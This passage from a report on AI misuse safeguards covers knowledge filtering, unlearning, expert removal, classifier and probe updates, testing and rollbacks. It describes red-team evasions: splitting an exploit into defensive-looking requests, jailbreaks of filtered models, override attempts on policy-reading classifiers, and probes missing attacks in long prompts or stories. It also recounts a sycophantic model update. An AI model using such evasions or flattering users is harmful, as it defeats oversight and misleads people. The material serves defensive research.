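By contrast, every token that a filter misses has its full effect on the model. The leakage also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

For a more realistic test, researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on biology to measure how much text it needed to catch up with a model that had nothing removed.

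| Method of removal | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the reserved weights was thus as durable as strict filtering and preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry than filtering did, but training needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. However, even the larger model had less than a twenty-seventh as many weights as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and it was too weak for tests such as WMDP to give meaningful results. The researchers measured only how well it predicted text about biology, which may not reflect what it could help someone do.

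Before deleting the reserved weights, the developer can save a copy of the complete model for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects, each with its own removable module. By combining the modules differently, the developer can get the equivalent of many differently filtered models from one training run. A simpler design based on adapters came about as close to matching filtering as the modular design did, but it did worse when only some of the text had labels.

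These designs make it easy to change who can access a subject, since the developer only has to add or remove a module. They don't help with a subject that nobody thought of before training, because that knowledge is spread throughout the main weights. Giving it its own module would mean repeating pretraining.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Jin and colleagues try to remove this limitation with a method called REX, which works on models that have already been through pretraining. It applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few of them, such as 8 out of 256. REX has four steps:

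1. Add new experts. The researchers count how often each expert handles hazardous text and subtract how often it handles general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference and weaken the originals.
2. Move the knowledge. They train the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Additional penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
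3. Delete the new experts, then use a light round of RMU on what remains.
4. Put the new experts back for post-training, so that any hazardous knowledge the model picks up goes into them, and delete them again before release.

The researchers tested REX on three models, including the 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 and a 26-billion-weight Gemma 4. The table gives scores on the full WMDP-Bio test, where guessing scores 25%. The last three columns show scores after the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

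| Model | Original | After REX | REX, fine-tuned with new experts in place | REX, fine-tuned without them | RMU alone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

REX withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did on all three models. The results for cybersecurity were better still, with scores between 27% and 34% after fine-tuning with the new experts in place. But the best figures depend on the developer fine-tuning the model before deleting the experts. Someone who downloaded the model after step 3 and fine-tuned it would get results like those in the fifth column, where much of the knowledge returned. The fine-tuning data also contained no life science, so the experiment doesn't show how well REX would resist someone deliberately training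 the model on hazardous text.

With the experts deleted but no round of RMU, the three models still scored between 63% and 70%. Much of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the old weights, even though the hazardous text no longer updated them. This also gives reason to doubt that filtering only the last stage of pretraining would be enough, since that too relies on old knowledge fading once the model stops training on hazardous text.

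Qwen3.5 also lost some general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell by about 5 percentage points, from 82.4% for the original model to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts changed the score by less than 3 points, but that figure compares the model with and without the new experts at the end of the process.

A developer could apply REX to a newly hazardous subject without repeating pretraining. This would require text on the subject, another round of training and a full set of tests. That is still much more work than retraining a classifier, but it could be done between major releases. Undoing the removal is much easier. When the researchers put the new experts back into Qwen3.5, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32% to 81% with no further training.

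### When a new jailbreak needs no patch

The speed of changing what was removed matters less if the developer rarely needs to change it. A jailbreak can't extract facts that the model never learned, so if the developer removed the right material and that material doesn't change much, it doesn't have to retrain the model when a new jailbreak appears. A classifier may need a repair for each new technique.

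O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They attacked their models with prompts containing 16 example answers and with text from an automated search similar to GCG. The filtered models gave fewer correct answers than the unfiltered one under both attacks, although the researchers hadn't prepared them for either. On the test with hidden choices, the filtered models stayed close to chance.

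The argument applies more to facts than to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was more vulnerable to prompts with harmful examples than its unfiltered counterpart, and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. A developer will still have to patch jailbreaks that exploit those tendencies.

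Even for facts, removal works only if it is nearly complete and the model can't get the missing material from a search tool or the user. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that difference may come from clever guessing, but some may be knowledge that the filter missed, which a new jailbreak could still bring out. To remove that knowledge, the developer would have to train another model or try unlearning, and until then it would have to rely on a classifier to block the subject.

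## Changing which subjects count as hazardous

Sometimes a developer has to change what it blocks. This differs from responding to a jailbreak, which is a new way of asking for something the developer already wants to block. Scientists may realise that a line of research is more dangerous than anyone thought, or a safeguard may turn out to stop patients from asking about their own test results. In such cases the classifier or filter may be working as the developer intended, so the developer has to change the rule first.

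Changing which subjects count as hazardous also makes some existing training labels wrong, so the developer has to find and replace them before retraining. After a jailbreak, the existing labels remain correct, and the developer adds examples of the new attack. A rule change also requires the developer to decide exactly what should count as hazardous, which more computing power won't settle.

### Reopening biology in Claude Fable 5

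Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would turn away many harmless ones. It narrowed the block on 7 August.

Anthropic started so broadly because, by its account, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find anywhere else. Much of biology is also dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe their project in much the same words as these researchers.

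A broad block is easier to build than a narrow one, because the classifier mostly has to recognise that a question is about biology, not separate questions that look alike. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Launching earlier meant that users had their work interrupted. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, and a running joke that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made.

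To narrow the block, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Then they produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This took "several weeks". Anthropic doesn't break that time down, but judging by Sangfor's 16-hour rounds, most of it probably went to writing the rules, consulting experts and checking the result rather than to training.

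In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare workers can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The classifier also still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

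The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmful requests got past the old and new classifiers, so outsiders can tell that the update interrupts users much less often, but not whether it made the system easier to misuse. Raising the threshold alone could also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would avoid some of those misses.

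Anthropic has also reduced the effects of the block without changing the blocked subjects for all users. By August, the system sent blocked biology questions to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8 it used at launch, so users whose questions were blocked probably got better answers. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals who pass its checks access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

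### Redrawing the line in cybersecurity

Anthropic changed a different restriction when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model may now search the source code that programmers write for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Its classifiers still block the development of exploits, which turn a vulnerability into a working attack. They also block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because people who search a program without its source code are more often attackers.

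The rule for Fable 5 was harder to apply. Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and as a safety margin it also blocked many searches that those models could handle. A classifier can't determine from a request alone what other models can do, and the answer changes as they improve. The new rule is probably easier to train a classifier on because it depends on whether the code is compiled, which a classifier can usually detect, although Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for the change.

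The old rule also shows how a subject can become less hazardous without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated it as severe. Today it would rate the same jailbreak at zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer that never revisits its rules will end up blocking things that attackers can easily get elsewhere.

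The new boundary came with a new model version, but it could have been introduced without one. Opus 5 already allowed searches in source code, and the August biology update had changed a rule by retraining only the classifier. A new version creates extra work because the developer has to recheck the probe in the cyber safeguard. It also makes the effect of the new rule hard to measure. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but the model, the classifier and the rule had all changed.

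Outside testing of Fable 5.1 shows that a narrower rule can let through parts of an attack. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model help with attacks on known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy permits. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done the same without Fable 5.1.

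Retraining the classifier on the same rules wouldn't prevent this, because it labelled each request correctly. Anthropic would have to forbid some of the individual steps, which defenders also need, or find a way to recognise the combination across separate conversations.

### Classifiers that read the rules

Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples, so the classifier learns the rules only indirectly, and changing a rule requires retraining. OpenAI released a different kind of classifier in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the content to judge, then reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

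OpenAI first built this kind of classifier, called Safety Reasoner, for its own use. OpenAI taught it to apply a policy to content by rewarding it during training for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. OpenAI says it can now change its policies in live systems faster than it could retrain a classifier, but doesn't give either time. It often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, much as Anthropic did with biology.

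The flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a classifier applied several policies to each piece of content and was counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 120 billion weights, scored 46.3%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The all-or-nothing scoring makes these figures lower than a classifier's typical accuracy on a single policy. With five policies and independent mistakes, for example, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47% ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$). OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used.

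OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One compared several openly available classifiers on five public safety tests and a set of their own policies. Their paper, *AdaGuard*, presents their own policy-reading model of the same name. In this selection from their results, F1 is out of 100, and the unfamiliar policies are those kept out of AdaGuard's training.

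| Classifier | Reads a policy in use? | Average F1 | F1 on unfamiliar policies | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | No | 74.6 | 73.7 | 0.8 seconds |
| WildGuard, 7B | No | 78.7 | 77.5 | 1.4 seconds |
| AdaGuard, without reasoning | Yes | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.6 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Yes | 90.5 | 86.7 | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | Yes | 82.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 seconds |

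The policy-reading classifiers did better in this comparison, but Llama Guard and WildGuard had learned fixed lists of categories that didn't necessarily match the test policies. The result is compatible with OpenAI's warning, since a classifier that reads the right policy can outperform one trained on the wrong policy, and one trained for the exact rule may outperform both. gpt-oss-safeguard made more mistakes at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, and took almost eight times as long.

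A classifier that takes a policy as input can also misapply it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five such classifiers and found them "far from reliable", especially when rules depended on one another or a policy defined new concepts.

The other drawback is the need for more computing power. In a comparison on a single chip, *BabelSafe* (2026) measured an average of 13.3 seconds per item for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.05 seconds for a version of Llama Guard with 1 billion weights. The larger model took roughly 250 times as long, though the difference in size explains part of the gap. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reduced the delay by training a classifier to reason in ten compressed internal steps instead of in words. It ran roughly 11 times as fast as a general reasoning model of about the same size and averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of policy-reading classifiers.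 OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. Anthropic estimated about 1% extra for its latest classifiers, but the two companies may not count in the same way.

OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner less often by putting small, fast classifiers in front of it. For biology and self-harm, these flag anything that might be on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they flag. In some cases it checks an answer while the user is already reading it, and the system can still intervene. But if the fast classifier doesn't flag a newly hazardous subject, Safety Reasoner never examines it, so a new policy wouldn't be enough and OpenAI would also have to retrain the fast classifier.

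A model that follows written instructions might also follow instructions that an attacker hides in the content it is classifying. In OpenAI's tests of ordinary chat, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51% of attempts to override its instructions, compared with 64% for the model it was based on. OpenAI doesn't recommend using it for chat and didn't run this test on classification, so the figures are only a reason for caution.

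### Changing the rule after removing the knowledge

A developer that relies on knowledge removal instead has to do more training whenever the rules change. If a subject is newly classed as hazardous, the developer has to repeat pretraining with a new filter or try unlearning. If a filter turns out to have been too broad, more training is also needed, because the model never learned the excluded material and no change of settings can supply it.

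The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still resisted learning the missing subject after about 17 hours of training on it with two high-end chips. This resistance helps against attackers, but it would also hinder a developer that wanted to give doctors access to the same knowledge. The developer could presumably succeed with more text and more chips, and would then have to test the new weights.

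Anthropic could unblock much of biology in August by retraining the classifier because Fable 5 already contained the knowledge. If Anthropic had filtered biology out of the training data as broadly as the classifier blocked it at launch, retraining the classifier would have achieved very little. Methods that confine a subject to removable weights avoid this problem, but only for subjects the developer has already set apart.

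O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to restore knowledge to a filtered model. The developer could keep the hazardous material in a database and let the model search it only when working for a trusted user. This requires no training, and the developer can add or withdraw documents at any time. It works because a filtered model can still use text it is given, which is also the main weakness of filtering.

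### Knowledge that arrives after training

A filter can remove only documents that exist when the developer assembles the training data. Fable 5.1's training data, for example, ends in June 2026. The model can still read a paper published in July if a search tool returns it or a user uploads it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use such a text. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from their collection of hazardous material and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but very easy with it. Each model answered every question with and without the corresponding abstract in its prompt.

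When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. Models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles the processing of hazardous text, did badly even when given the answer. Combining the two methods therefore protects against more attacks than either does alone. But all the defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and then supplied the abstract. This combined attack requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens open-weight models.

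The test was easy because each answer was in a short passage that a layperson could understand. It doesn't show that a filtered model could work through fifty new papers and plan an experiment, since the model might lack the background. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can give the model a search tool can use the tool directly, so the model may add little. Their argument is more convincing for looking up one fact than for connecting many. The models in the experiment had only 6.9 billion weights, and a frontier model is likely to be better at connecting facts.

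A classifier judges the request and the answer, regardless of where the knowledge came from. If its rules cover the subject, it can block an answer based on a paper published that morning, but it may fail to recognise the subject if the paper uses terms absent from its training.

### A hazard recognised late

Mirror bacteria are a hazard that developers had little reason to include in their rules before the end of 2024. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made entirely of the opposite forms.

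Nobody has made mirror bacteria. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that they could be extremely dangerous to people, animals and plants. The group feared that the bacteria could resist many of the body's immune defences. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) put the capability at least a decade away but noted that scientists had begun early work towards it. Some of those who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology, according to an article by two signatories for Think Global Health.

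Suppose a developer had decided that month to block its deployed model from helping to make mirror bacteria. With a policy-reading classifier, it could have added a paragraph to the policy, tested it on sample requests and released it, perhaps within days. But *SafePyramid* found this kind of classifier especially unreliable with newly defined concepts. Mirror bacteria would have been such a concept, so the new paragraph would have been most useful as a stopgap.

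For a trained classifier, the developer would have added the subject to the harmful half of the constitution, and added topics such as chemistry lessons on mirror-image molecules, drugs that contain them, and news about the warning itself to the harmless half. A model whose training ended before December 2024 couldn't have known about the warning, so the developer would have had to describe it before asking the model to write examples. Experts would then have had to decide which research to leave open, which could take weeks, judging by the Fable 5 update. In the meantime, the developer could have blocked the whole subject, which would have annoyed far fewer people than blocking all of biology because few people ask about mirror bacteria.

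Refusal training would have used similar examples, but it would also have required another round of post-training and tests of the new weights.

Filtering would have required the most work. O'Brien and colleagues defined their target with a test that covers six topics, including dual-use virology, bioterrorism and viral vectors, but not mirror life. They took their keywords from papers on that kind of hazardous biology, so a paper on mirror-image proteins could have passed through unless it contained two of the terms. The developer would have had to extend the filter and repeat pretraining to cover one more subject.

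A developer would also have struggled to choose which documents to remove, because no recipe for a mirror bacterium existed. The relevant knowledge was spread across ordinary work in protein chemistry and synthetic biology, most of which the developer would want the model to keep. A developer that tried unlearning would have faced the same choice. Removing the scientists' warning could even backfire, because a model that has never read about a danger may be worse at recognising a request that involves it.

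If the technology is at least ten years away, the developer could reasonably have left the filter until it trained its next model. But it would need a classifier for the subject even if the filter had worked perfectly, because the most useful papers for building a mirror bacterium will probably appear in those ten years. Some will come out after the training data for any given model was complete, and a filter can't stop that model from reading them later.

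## Testing and releasing an update

After a developer retrains a classifier or a model, it still has to test and release the new version, which can take longer than the training. Sangfor trains its classifier in 6 hours, while OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the previous version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, when it withdrew an update in April 2025. OpenAI had nothing to train, because it had been serving the previous version only days before. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the switch took that long because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

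### What developers have to test again

A model update needs every test that a classifier update needs, and several more.

| What to test | After a classifier update | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | The new attack, variations on it, and older attacks | The same, with and without the classifiers |
| False positives | Harmless requests that the classifier blocks | The same, plus harmless requests that the model refuses |
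| Speed and cost | Delay and computation that the classifier adds | The same, plus the model's own |
| Integration | Whether a flag really stops the answer in every product | The same, plus whether probes work with the new weights |
| General ability | No change expected | Mathematics, coding, writing and so on |
| Behaviour | No change expected | Tone, honesty, and conversations with vulnerable users |
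| Dangerous capabilities | No change expected | Weapons and cyberattacks, including any knowledge removed earlier |

Even the classifier tests take a lot of work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests used nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five harmful, all different in kind from the training data. The harmless sets included questions about past security incidents and coding requests that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmful sets included attacks spread over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

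One standard kind of probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. A developer that tested it only on short prompts would have thought it worked. A probe that looks for the most suspicious stretch of text, instead of averaging over the whole prompt, largely fixed this. It missed 3% of the long attacks, but 42% of those rewritten as stories. Google has used these findings in probes that now protect Gemini.

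A developer also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. With different weights, they would have chosen a different threshold, so two developers could get the same test results and release different classifiers.

OpenAI tests each candidate model update on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experts spend time talking to it. Safety tests, which focus mostly on malicious users, can block the launch. If the model might be among the most capable, OpenAI also tests whether it could help with severe harms such as biological weapons, and has people try to break its safeguards. A small number of users then try the new version. Even with this testing, by May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new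 post-training.

### Testing Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed public account of how a company tests a new classifier system comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. Their final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its probe gives an exchange a score above a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

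$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both read the text agree more often, so the second adds less.

The probe is only a weighted sum of numbers from the model's layers, but training it presents a problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If the training pushed the probe to recognise harm in every token, it would learn to distrust innocent openings. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and minimise

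$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $y$ is the label. The weight $w_t$ is large where the probe's scores are highest, and $\tau$ controls how strongly those tokens dominate the loss. A harmless opening in a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag can stop an answer.

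From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, meaning that it classified real traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. This was a test of a new design, and a developer is unlikely to spend a month on every small patch. But the test took far longer than any classifier training time that developers have published.

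The researchers also paid people to attack the system and three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got its target to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards.

| Design | Computation relative to the first design | Serious holes per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
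| One exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The last design needs about one fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, the researchers' baseline. The improvement in its refusal rate is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. But when the researchers built their own version of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The last design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

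Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the last design. They found one serious hole and no universal jailbreak. If the system had been only as robust as the pair of text classifiers, they would have expected to find

$$198 \times 0.00878 \approx 1.7$$

holes, where 0.00878 is the earlier rate per thousand attempts. One hole instead of 1.7 could easily be luck. The campaigns also protected different models and used partly different questions. The results therefore show more convincingly that Anthropic made the system cheaper without obviously weakening it than that it made the system stronger.

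Serious holes also take a long time to find. The one in the last design took 30 hours of work to find, and a universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100. An afternoon of testing a retrained classifier will probably not reveal anything comparable. A developer that wants to release a patch within a day can replay old attacks against it, but must do much of the search for new ones after release. Even a long campaign can miss holes. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the pair of text classifiers, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

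Cunningham and colleagues conclude that faults in the surrounding software, like the one Sharma and colleagues found, can act as jailbreaks however good the classifier is. For every update, a developer therefore has to test the whole system in every environment where it runs.

Automated tests let a developer try many versions quickly, but a developer that relies on them alone may end up with a classifier that does well on those test cases and badly on others. The researchers recommend regular testing by people as well. They ran a similar risk themselves when they chose the best weights for combining pairs of classifiers on the same jailbreaks they used to measure the results. This probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger text classifier.

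### Probes tie the classifier to the model

A text classifier can work on answers from any model, although the developer should check it again when the model changes. But when Anthropic replaces Sonnet 4.5 with another model, it has to fit a new probe, which means running its training examples through the new model and recording the internal activity.

Fitting the probe itself takes little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples for a probe, and they could train several versions at once. But Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts in the training data made training take 22 times the computing resources, because the recorded activity no longer fitted in the chips' memory. Their cyberattack experiments use a single version of Gemini, so they don't show how much work each new version of the model creates.

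A developer that makes only a small change to the model may still need to replace the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes on updated versions of two small open-weight models. The probes were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, higher than a random negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about 14% of the probes with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

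The threshold may no longer be right after an update, even when AUC hardly changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to updated versions of the models. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes needed attention.

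The two measures can disagree because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount $\delta$ to every score $s$, the order stays the same, but the share of harmless prompts at or above the threshold $T$ becomes

$$P(s+\delta \ge T) = P(s \ge T-\delta)$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise a 1% false positive rate to 15%. A service with ten million harmless requests a day would then see 1.5 million flags instead of 100,000. In Anthropic's system, this would first increase computing costs, because a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to the second classifier. But the shift would also affect refusals, since the probe's score counts for more than half of the final verdict.

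This fault is easy to repair if the developer looks for it. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them again. In all nine comparisons from the first half of their study, this brought the false positive rate back to its target without new labels. The developer still needs harmful prompts to check whether the probe misses more attacks than before.

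Duan instead keeps the probe and translates the new model's activity into the form it had before the update. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in one experiment, but Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method, the false positive rate often remained far from its target.

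A patch to the model's refusals can damage a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-weight model on just 256 refusal examples lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. Duan found that probes for the same kind of prompt were fairly stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases. Since the results differ, a developer would have to check its probes after every such patch. *Relative Representations* also tests a more portable kind of probe, which compares each prompt with a fixed set of reference prompts instead of reading the model's activity directly.

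Fitting a new probe may not fully restore performance either. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers trained a model to write better code and tracked a probe unrelated to misuse. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Some of the information may have become harder to read from the model's activity, in which case the developer would have to rely more on the text classifier.

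Developers can therefore update a classifier without changing the model, but if the classifier includes a probe, they can't safely release new model weights without a matching probe. During a gradual rollout, they need both the old and new probes until the rollout is complete. If they return to the old model, they have to restore its probe too.

### Going back to an earlier version

Withdrawing a bad update is the fastest way to change a model's weights, because the replacement already exists. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff could see the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. Free users had it by Tuesday, and OpenAI planned to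 finish the change for paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and most of the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The update combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together they seem to have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The same could happen with safety patches, so a developer that tests each patch separately still has to test them together.

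A rollback only fixes faults that the update introduced, and it also removes the update's useful changes, which could include fixes for jailbreaks. If a new jailbreak also works on the previous version, going back to that version won't stop it. The developer can go back further, to a model too weak to give dangerous help, but users then lose the newer model's abilities. A fallback uses the weaker model for selected requests only.

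Fixing a jailbreak by retraining is also harder when older versions of the model are still in use. Customers build products around a particular version and test their instructions on it, so developers often keep that version running after they release a new one. Anthropic, for example, still used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. If a developer repairs only the latest model, attackers can keep using the same jailbreak on an older one. The developer therefore has to retrain and test each version or persuade customers to switch to a repaired one.

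A text classifier can screen the traffic to all of these versions, so one update may be enough, but each version needs its own probes.

### What policies and laws require

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out Anthropic's former ASL-3 deployment standard, which the company had to meet before releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. One criterion, "rapid remediation", required Anthropic to show that it would find and repair jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

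The criterion measured repair time by its effect on the attacker, not in hours or days. This is sensible because the same delay can be harmless for one threat and disastrous for another, but it also made the rule hard for outsiders to check. The criterion covered detection as well as repair. If Anthropic couldn't put the full safeguards in place immediately, the policy allowed it to temporarily block answers, use a weaker model for some subjects, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If none of these was enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 standard gave the company a reason to build stronger safeguards.

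The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no separate criterion for repairs, so it no longer requires Anthropic to show that it can repair jailbreaks quickly, though Anthropic may still repair them as quickly as before. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and continued testing. It also recommends that all frontier developers either restrict what their models do or quickly detect and act on misuse.

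The two policies also differ on when a changed model needs new tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly if it was much more capable than the last one tested, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish this testing within about a month. A small refusal patch alone wouldn't normally have triggered it.

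Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on its models' risks and any notable changes to its safeguards. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic can therefore wait until the next report to describe an ordinary classifier update, or a refusal patch that doesn't make the model more capable.

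California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. On a plain reading, retraining a separate classifier doesn't require a new report, because the model stays the same. A small refusal patch modifies the model, but probably not substantially enough to require a report.

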